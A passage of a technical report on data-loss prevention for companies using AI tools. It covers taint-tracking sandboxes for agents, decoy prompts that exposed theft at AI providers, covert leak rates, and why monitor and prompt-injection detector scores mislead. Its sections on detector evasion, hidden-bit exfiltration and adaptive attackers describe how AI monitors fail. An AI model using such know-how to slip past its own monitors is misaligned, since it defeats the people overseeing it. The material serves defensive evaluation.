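Flowsh, which researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere described in November 2026, extends the method to agents that run commands on a computer. The effects of a command are hard to predict, because one line can start other programs that open files and contact servers. Flowsh therefore runs each command in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can watch what happens:

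1. It starts with the labels of whatever the agent has already read.
2. It adds the label of each file that the command opens and each reply that arrives from the network.
3. Before a request leaves, a proxy checks whether the destination may receive data with the combined label, and holds back any request that fails.
4. It keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow it or a person approves.
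5. It stores the label with each saved file, so the restriction still applies when another agent opens the file next week.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues tested Flowsh on 19 prompt-injection cases. No attack succeeded, even when they assumed the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

Flowsh also needed fewer approvals from a person than a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. It needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on 17 office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. That would be a good trade for many companies. Anthropic reports that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests add up, so asking less often leads to better decisions.

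The method itself causes some of the lost tasks. If an agent has read both the customer list and the price plan, the system may refuse to let it email the contractor even when the email mentions no prices, because the system tracks what the agent has read rather than what the email contains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. Language models make this worse because they process all their input together, so it's hard to tell which source a given sentence came from. The paper suggests labels that estimate how much information a result carries about each source. These would allow more tasks, but the system would no longer give a firm guarantee. Prudentia, another system that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers, is more cautious and has the agent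 plan around the restrictions.

The choice of rule also matters for DLP. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule that permits a transfer if every recipient may read the data, or if the agent has read only trusted material. The second condition protects against prompt injection while leaving users free to share what they like. But the rule treats a dishonest employee as a trusted source, so the employee could tell the agent to send the customer list to a competitor. A company that wants to stop insiders has to require the first condition for every transfer, and accept that the agent will sometimes refuse a transfer the employee was entitled to make.

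All these systems depend on someone labelling the data correctly at the start. Darktrace, a security vendor, warns that identifying, labelling and tracking data is slow and error-prone. A company can take many labels from its existing access lists, but these are often out of date. Labels can also get lost. Flowsh stores them in a hidden file attribute that usually disappears when someone emails the file or copies it to a USB stick.

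Data is harder to track when people handle it than when agents do. Vendors such as Cyberhaven sell products that trace a company's data throughout its lifecycle. Software on a laptop can record that a paragraph came from a merger file, but it can't trace text that an employee retypes from memory. For now, the strongest guarantees apply to agents, because all the company information an agent receives passes through software first.

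### Decoy records

A decoy is a fake record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as an invented customer with a working email address or a key to an empty cloud account. If someone writes to the customer or tries the key, the record has leaked. A decoy can reveal a leak that every other control missed, but it doesn't prevent leaks.

The largest recent test covered the AI services that monitors and employees send text to. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used services about two million prompts containing decoys. Each decoy appeared in only one request, so when someone used it, Dragos could identify the prompt, model and privacy setting involved. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and services that did not follow their own privacy settings.

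KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that none of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest case, an attacker stole a couple of hundred decoy Amazon cloud keys during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request Dragos sent to that provider in those periods, including some the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a setting that forbids the provider to keep prompts couldn't have prevented the theft, because the attacker copied each prompt before the provider would have stored it.

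Prompts also leaked without a break-in. Some resellers on an open marketplace offered the lowest price for a model, recorded the prompts and tried the passwords in them. An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the decoy links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes that prompts took to reach a model, and several hundred of them went through a system it couldn't identify. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes prompts to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew 125 endpoints from its no-retention option. It said the tests showed no breach of its own systems.

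A list of permitted destinations therefore offers less protection if it includes a gateway of this kind, because the company at the permitted address may be only the first of several to receive the text. The results also matter for monitors that send extracted text to an outside model under no-retention terms, as dope.security's does. Dragos didn't name the three providers, so the study isn't evidence against any particular one. A company can test its own supplier the same way, by sending a few uploads with unique decoy keys through the monitor and watching for attempts to use them.

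Decoys in a customer table work less reliably because the thief may never touch them. If the table contains *k* decoys and the thief contacts a random share *s* of the customers, the chance of hitting at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

A thief who contacts 5% of the customers has a 40% chance of contacting at least one decoy if there are ten, and a 92% chance if there are 50. A thief who only wants to look up one person will almost certainly miss them all. The company also has to keep the decoys out of its invoices and sales figures, and the few people who do that will know which records are fake.

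### Volume limits and the leak rate

A volume limit caps how much one sender, or the whole company, can send to outside systems in a given time. If each employee can upload 50 MB a day, one employee would need 40 days to send a 2 GB customer database, which gives the company time to notice. The limit should apply to the total across all destinations, since a sender could otherwise upload 50 MB to each of ten sites. Teams that work with video or large designs will need higher limits or an approved route for big files.

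The insider or malware may not upload files at all, however. Suppose a program on one laptop hides data in requests that look entirely normal. If it can choose among 4,096 harmless wordings and 16 sending times, each request carries 12 + 4 = 16 hidden bits. The time it needs, in days, is

*T* = *S* / (*b* × *n*)

where *S* is the size of the secret in bits, *b* the number of hidden bits in each request and *n* the number of requests a day. At 5,000 requests a day, the program can send 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. The table assumes that the requests are evenly spaced over 24 hours.

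| Secret | Requests needed | Time at 5,000 a day | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a merger will go ahead (1 bit) | 1 | 17 seconds | 29 minutes |
| A card number (54 bits) | 4 | About 1 minute | 2 hours |
| An encryption key (256 bits) | 16 | Under 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| A customer file (1 MB) | 500,000 | 100 days | 27 years |
| A customer database (1 GB) | 500 million | 274 years | 27,000 years |

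The limit protects the database very well, but the customer file is less safe than the 100 days suggest. Text like this often compresses to about a quarter of its size, which cuts the time to 25 days, and ten infected laptops could then send it in two and a half. A thief may also want only part of the file. The names and phone numbers of the hundred best customers might take up 5,000 bytes, which one laptop can send in half a day.

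No practical limit on requests is low enough to protect the key. Cutting the laptop from 5,000 requests a day to 50 would make the web almost unusable for its owner, and the key would still have leaked by the end of a working day.

### Small secrets

The company can't rely on stopping a key from leaving, so it has to make a stolen key less useful. In a statement quoted by SC Media, Amazon's cloud division advises customers to avoid long-term access keys and give software temporary ones. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, gives its programmers' automated jobs a short-lived key when they run, with only the permissions they need.

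Many companies leave old credentials working. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) found 221,303 working credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. One of them gave access to 393 GB of personal information, and anyone who downloaded the dataset could have used that credential without needing a hidden code.

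Short-lived keys don't help if the thief uses them quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr left decoy Amazon keys on deliberately exposed servers. Over six days, thieves took 53 of them and tried to use each within ten seconds. In the Dragos study, some first attempts took hours, but a one-hour key would still have been valid for most of the thefts that hrbrmstr recorded. Malware that stays on the laptop can also send each new key as it arrives. With hourly keys, that takes only 384 of its 5,000 daily requests.

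Restricting what a key can do is therefore at least as important as replacing it often. A key that works only from the company's own servers is useless to a thief elsewhere, and one that can read only a single folder can't expose the whole database. These restrictions block legitimate use when a server moves or a job changes, and if the system that issues temporary keys goes down, everything that depends on it stops. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, recommends replacing any key that someone may have pasted into a prompt. McDaniel's employer sells software that finds such keys, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

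If news of a planned merger leaks, the company can't replace it as it would a stolen password. A single outgoing request can reveal the plan, and the information stays valuable until the merger is announced. The best protection is to limit how many people and systems have the information, which includes keeping the merger files away from any AI agent that doesn't need them.

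## Measuring whether the monitor works

An AI monitor can classify almost every request correctly and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the example company's monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. On a day with 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited, it catches 90 of the prohibited ones. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Its precision is therefore 90 / 5,090, or 1.8%.

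### The base-rate problem

In general,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of requests that are prohibited. Because *p* is only 0.0001 here, better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 prohibited requests would still have a precision of only 2.0%. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate has to fall to 90 / 999,900, or about 0.009%. That is one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless requests.

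Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, using the example of a computer system that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be true.

At three minutes per alarm, reviewing 5,090 alarms a day takes about 250 hours, which is full-time work for more than 30 people. A false positive rate of 0.009% produces 180 alarms a day, which one or two people can review.

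These figures assume that the monitor reads every request. In the earlier coverage example, the model judged 712,215 requests, including only 37 of the 100 prohibited ones. At the same error rates, it would raise 33 true alarms and about 3,600 false ones, a precision of 0.9%.

A buyer also has to ask whether a quoted false positive rate is per request or per piece of a request. If the monitor splits a contract into 14 pieces and each has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole contract is up to 6.8%. The reviewers' workload depends on the per-request rate, which can be much higher than the per-piece rate.

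### Accuracy on sensitive documents

*Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a May 2026 SANS Institute study by Davis, tests how well language models classify sensitive data. It covers both small and large models. The small ones matter particularly for DLP because a company can more easily afford to run them on all its traffic.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* reports results for TorchSight, an open-source scanner. Its developer trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 78,358 samples and tested it on 1,000 synthetic documents. 250 of the documents were safe, and the rest contained personal data, credentials, malicious material such as attack code, or financial, medical or confidential information.

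| System | Right category | Safe documents flagged | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchSight's model | 95.0% | 2.0% | 4.4 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | 13 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | 6 s |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | 24 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | 14 s |
| 48 pattern rules | 52.7% | 12.8% | 0.0002 s |

For DLP, TorchSight's recall is better than the 95.0% suggests. Of its 50 errors, 32 were medical documents that it labelled as personal or confidential, which a monitor would still have blocked. The published totals imply that it labelled none of the 600 documents containing sensitive data as safe. The seven unsafe documents it passed were all malicious material.

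The main problem is TorchSight's 2.0% false positive rate. More than 99% of the documents it flagged in this test were unsafe, but so were three-quarters of all the documents in the test. At the same false positive rate, the example company would get 20,000 false alarms a day, and precision would be only 0.5% even with perfect recall. Ordinary traffic should be easier than this test, which included safe documents chosen because they look dangerous. But the false positive rate would have to be more than 200 times lower for half the alarms to be correct.

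The comparison with commercial models also gives TorchSight an advantage. The same person wrote its training data and the test documents, and trained it with the prompt that all the models received in the test. The commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones with better prompts would probably do better. On 500 documents from public collections, TorchSight's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrank from 15 percentage points to 7. It did worst on a set of medical transcriptions, the only collection the developer had deliberately kept out of training. It labelled 82% of them correctly, while the other models tested got all of them right.

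Some of the recorded errors were labelling mistakes. Two reviewers relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels. The model's answers had differed from those labels in 25 cases, and the reviewers found that the label was wrong in 15 of them. A test meant to measure an error rate of 0.01% needs a person to check every case where the model's answer and the label differ.

### Accuracy on network records

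In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify attacks from records that describe connections without their content. Each record gave features such as duration, packet rate and the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received. On 200 records, about half of them attacks, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 79% of the time but flagged 28 of the 98 harmless connections. On 2,000 records, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

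The researchers then chose a new alarm threshold using 300 examples and tested it on the other 1,700. The F1 score rose to 0.69 and the model caught all 849 attacks, but it also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless connections. Flagging every connection would have scored 0.67, so an almost useless detector can have an F1 score that looks respectable.

Boosted decision trees, a conventional machine learning method, reached 95% accuracy on the same kind of data and ran ten to a hundred times faster. This suggests that a DLP system should use conventional software to judge size, timing and destination. The test shows little about how well language models handle documents such as contracts, because the models were small and the records were mostly numbers.

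### Figures from vendors

Vendors' accuracy figures are harder to use. Nightfall AI's *DLP's first GenAI detectors* claims "2x greater precision" than competitors, based on more than 5,000 data samples for each of its main detectors. If the claim held for the example company, precision would rise from 1.8% to about 3.5%. It might not hold, because precision depends on how many of the samples were sensitive. To work out the precision for their own traffic, a buyer should ask how many sensitive and how many harmless items the vendor tested, and how many of each the detector flagged.

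In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested detectors on 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public service chatbots and 159 attacks. GPT-5.1 caught 125 attacks and flagged three harmless prompts, a precision of 97.7%. If it had the same detection and false alarm rates on the example company's traffic, where leaks are much rarer, it would raise about 3,900 false alarms a day and its precision would fall to 2.0%.

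### Delay and cost

In the Singapore test, the general-purpose models took between 1.4 and 5.9 seconds per prompt. Two small classifiers took only 0.04 seconds but caught just 16% and 40% of the attacks, while the larger models caught 79% to 92%. A two-second delay is tolerable when someone uploads a file, but a single web page can trigger dozens of requests, and two seconds is too long to add to each one.

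More computation did not reliably improve accuracy. Reasoning internally before answering lowered the F1 score of every model tested. Combining two or three models sometimes helped a little, but every combination of four did worse than the best three of its members.

Running GPT-5 on 1,000 documents cost TorchSight's developer about $10. At that price, the example company would pay $10,000 a day to check its million daily requests. TorchSight's own model has no fee per document, but it takes 4.4 seconds for each one, so a million a day would keep 51 computers busy day and night. The company would need more computers to keep up during working hours.

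Running cheap checks first can greatly reduce this cost. Rehman and colleagues suggest using a fast conventional model for most traffic and a language model for the borderline cases. Suppose the first model clears 95% of the harmless requests and mistakenly clears 5 of the 100 prohibited ones. The language model then reads about 50,000 requests a day, and the bill falls from $10,000 to $500.

Precision improves too, because prohibited requests now make up about one in 530 of those the model reads. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the model would raise 86 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about a quarter would be true. In practice it would probably do worse, because the remaining requests are the ones that look most like leaks.

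Anything the screen clears never reaches the model, so the screen has to be chosen carefully. Pattern rules alone are not enough, because TorchSight's 48 rules recognised none of the medical or confidential documents. It is safer to clear specific types of request, such as a known program's routine checks for software updates.

Prices are also falling quickly. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $10,000 bill would be about $770 a year later. The rate varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models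 by a year or less. Companies that want to keep their traffic in-house should therefore have better options each year. Attackers also benefit, because the same budget pays for more attempts.

### Why published scores mislead

A detector's score on one set of test data can be a poor guide to its score on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen prompt injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench use the records that an AI agent's tools return, such as bank transactions or product listings. The table shows the share of injections that five of the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

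| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu tested it only on attacks outside that set, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. The training data also included most of the attacks in the τ-bench test, as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of those and 56% of the rest, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on similar-looking records, although Liu found no overlap with the test attacks. A DLP buyer should therefore ask whether a model's training data looked like outgoing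 business traffic.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of text. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails, but 30% of the harmless AgentDojo records and 67% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. In the tests by Zou and colleagues described earlier, PIGuard flagged only 0.7% of clean texts, but it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless records. Both figures can be correct, but they don't predict the false alarm rate on a company's own traffic.

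Results also depend on the alarm threshold. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless records that the test then scored, which makes the detectors look better than they would in use, where a company has to set the threshold in advance. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same type of detector five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold copied from a paper or an earlier version of the detector may therefore be far off.

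One detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) had an F1 score above 0.98 on text similar to its training data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts about security taken from public collections. No threshold gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 while keeping false alarms on these prompts to 10%. Training on extra harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that the researchers had written or selected for the purpose, but many remained on the public ones. The paper therefore treats how well a detector ranks prompts by risk as a separate question from whether it blocks too many legitimate ones.

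Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much detectors' scores gain from recognising the source of the test data. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin tested them the usual way, on examples held out from every collection, and also by leaving one whole collection out of training at a time and testing on that. AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random attack as riskier than a random harmless prompt, was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower when the whole collection was new.

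The classifiers had probably learned some shortcuts. Many of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so anything that identified the collection also revealed whether the prompt was an attack. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. In DLP, a model could similarly learn to recognize the layout of invented customer records, and then miss real ones from the company's own database.

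The wording of a model's instructions can matter as much as the data. Fomin asked the same model to judge the same prompts with four sets of instructions, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. It caught 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but with those instructions it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. A vendor that names its model but not the instructions leaves out much of what determines the result.

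Le and colleagues observed that even identical inputs can get different verdicts, although they had set their models to answer as predictably as possible. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, tests this kind of consistency by checking whether a model solves elementary tasks every time, on repeated runs and on closely related variants. A DLP monitor needs the same kind of test, because an insider can resend a file with small changes and needs only one wrong verdict.

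### Four separate scores

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing the monitor on its own traffic and scoring each stage separately.

| Score | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Send marked files by every application, file type and size in use | The share whose full text reaches the model |
| Recognition | Send invented records in plain, encoded and reworded form, along with harmless traffic | Recall for each form, and the false positive rate |
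| Injection | Add injected text to transfers that the monitor already blocks | The share that it then allows |
| Failure handling | Cause refusals, timeouts, oversized inputs and badly formatted answers | The share handled as the policy requires, and whether the log shows the failure |

If the monitor lets through everything it can't read, the share of prohibited transfers it stops is

*c* × (*u* × *r* × (1 − *i*) + (1 − *u*) × *b*)

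where *c* is the coverage, *u* the share of readable requests that get a usable answer, *r* the recall on those, *i* the success rate of injections, and *b* the share of unanswered requests that the monitor blocks. In the coverage example, *c* was 39% for prohibited transfers and *u* was 95%. With a recall of 90% and half of the unanswered requests blocked, the monitor stops 34% of careless transfers. If injections work 30% of the time, it stops 24% of the transfers that contain one. A single overall score of 34% would not show that coverage causes most of the loss.

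The coverage test has to start on an ordinary company laptop, because a file sent directly to the model skips the steps where text gets lost. For the recognition test, DataSIR can supply data in many encodings, but the company should add invented records in the layout of its own databases. It should never use real customer data, because any test transfer that gets through would leak it.

The team should test failure handling under load, because a monitor that answers in two seconds at night may time out on a busy Monday morning. They should measure how many requests the monitor lets through when that happens.

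### Choosing the harmless traffic

The false positive rate depends on which harmless requests go into the test. A random sample of the company's own traffic gives the rate that reviewers will experience. But that sample may contain few of the harmless requests that the monitor tends to flag by mistake, so the team should also build a second test set of these requests and report its rate separately.

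That set should include security bulletins that quote attacks, code, configuration files with placeholder passwords, and manuals with made-up card numbers. Le and colleagues also included harmless instructions that resemble attacks, such as requests to restore an earlier version of a document. Shire and Kim's results are a good reason to take these examples from real traffic rather than have the security team write them.

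The company can collect the random sample by running the monitor for a few weeks in a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything. Reviewers then check a sample of the alarms to estimate precision. Reviewing a random sample doesn't work for recall, because missed requests are too rare. If the monitor misses ten prohibited requests a day, they are mixed in with nearly a million allowed ones, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. The team has to measure recall by sending prohibited test transfers itself.

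### Attackers who adapt

Testing a monitor on a fixed set of injections shows how it handles existing attacks, but not how it would handle attackers who adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025), such attackers beat all twelve defences tested. Fomin treats adaptive tests and tests on unfamiliar data as complementary, because a monitor can pass either and fail the other. Liu calls the detection rates in the table above upper bounds, since an attacker who knew the detector would lower them.

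Le and colleagues used a program that keeps rewriting an attack until it works against the chatbots, but the program didn't adapt the attack to the study's detectors. The detectors' recall of up to 92% therefore doesn't show how well they would catch an attacker trying to evade them.

An adaptive test of a DLP monitor should give the testers what a real sender could have. Testers playing an insider need the company's procedures, any notice that appears after a blocked upload, and the wording of the policy, which a departing administrator could take with them. Testers simulating malware can automate thousands of attempts, but they should get no sign of the monitor's verdict if real malware would get none.

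The team should fix the number of attempts in advance and report how many targets the testers had compromised after 1, 10 and 100 tries. Finding no successful attack means little if the testers stopped after an afternoon. People who didn't build the monitor should run the test on a copy of the whole system. A simulation isn't enough, because it can wrongly predict how the real model behaves, as Pandey and Bhujang's did.

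### How many tests are enough

When an attack never succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate can still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

with 95% confidence. Pandey and Bhujang's open commands failed to change any of 120 classifications, which still allows a true rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, a sender who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

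| Attempts with no success | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 33,300 | 0.009% |

The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that the false positive rate is below the 0.009% needed for half the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to process about 33,300 harmless requests without a false alarm. A vendor's test on 1,000 documents is too small to show this, even if the product raises no false alarms.

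Measuring recall takes fewer tests. About 400 prohibited transfers are enough to measure a recall of 90% to within 3 percentage points. But the team needs that many for each figure it wants to rely on. If it divides 400 transfers among ten languages, it has only 40 for each, and the margin of error grows to about 9 points.

The attempts also have to be reasonably independent. If a tester writes one false approval and changes only the name in it 120 times, the result is closer to one test than to 120.

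### Testing again after every change

A monitor's results can change even when the company's policy stays the same, for example if the supplier replaces the model or an application starts sending prompts in a new format. Small changes in how the program passes text to the model can have large effects. TorchSight's accuracy dropped almost to zero when its developer sent documents through the model's chat interface, because the model continued the text instead of classifying it. In Liu's tests, Sheltron flagged 86% of the harmless τ-bench records when they carried a general label, but only 4.4% when the label identified them as the output of a tool.

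The company should therefore rerun all four tests after any change to the model, its instructions, the threshold or the software that extracts text. Its contract should require the supplier to announce model changes and keep the old version available for a while, so that the team can run both on the same transfers. The team should compare individual verdicts as well as totals. If the old version caught 900 of 1,000 transfers and the new one catches 905, the new one may still miss 40 that the old one caught, possibly all in one language or file type.

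The adaptive test needs new attacks each time the model changes, because attacks that worked on the old model may fail on the new one, and others may succeed. The team should also keep part of its test data away from the supplier, who could otherwise train the next version on it.

A company can detect most unannounced changes by sending a few harmless test files through each important route every day. If the files sent through one chatbot stop appearing in the monitor's log, the chatbot has probably changed its format, and the company can find out the next morning instead of after a leak.
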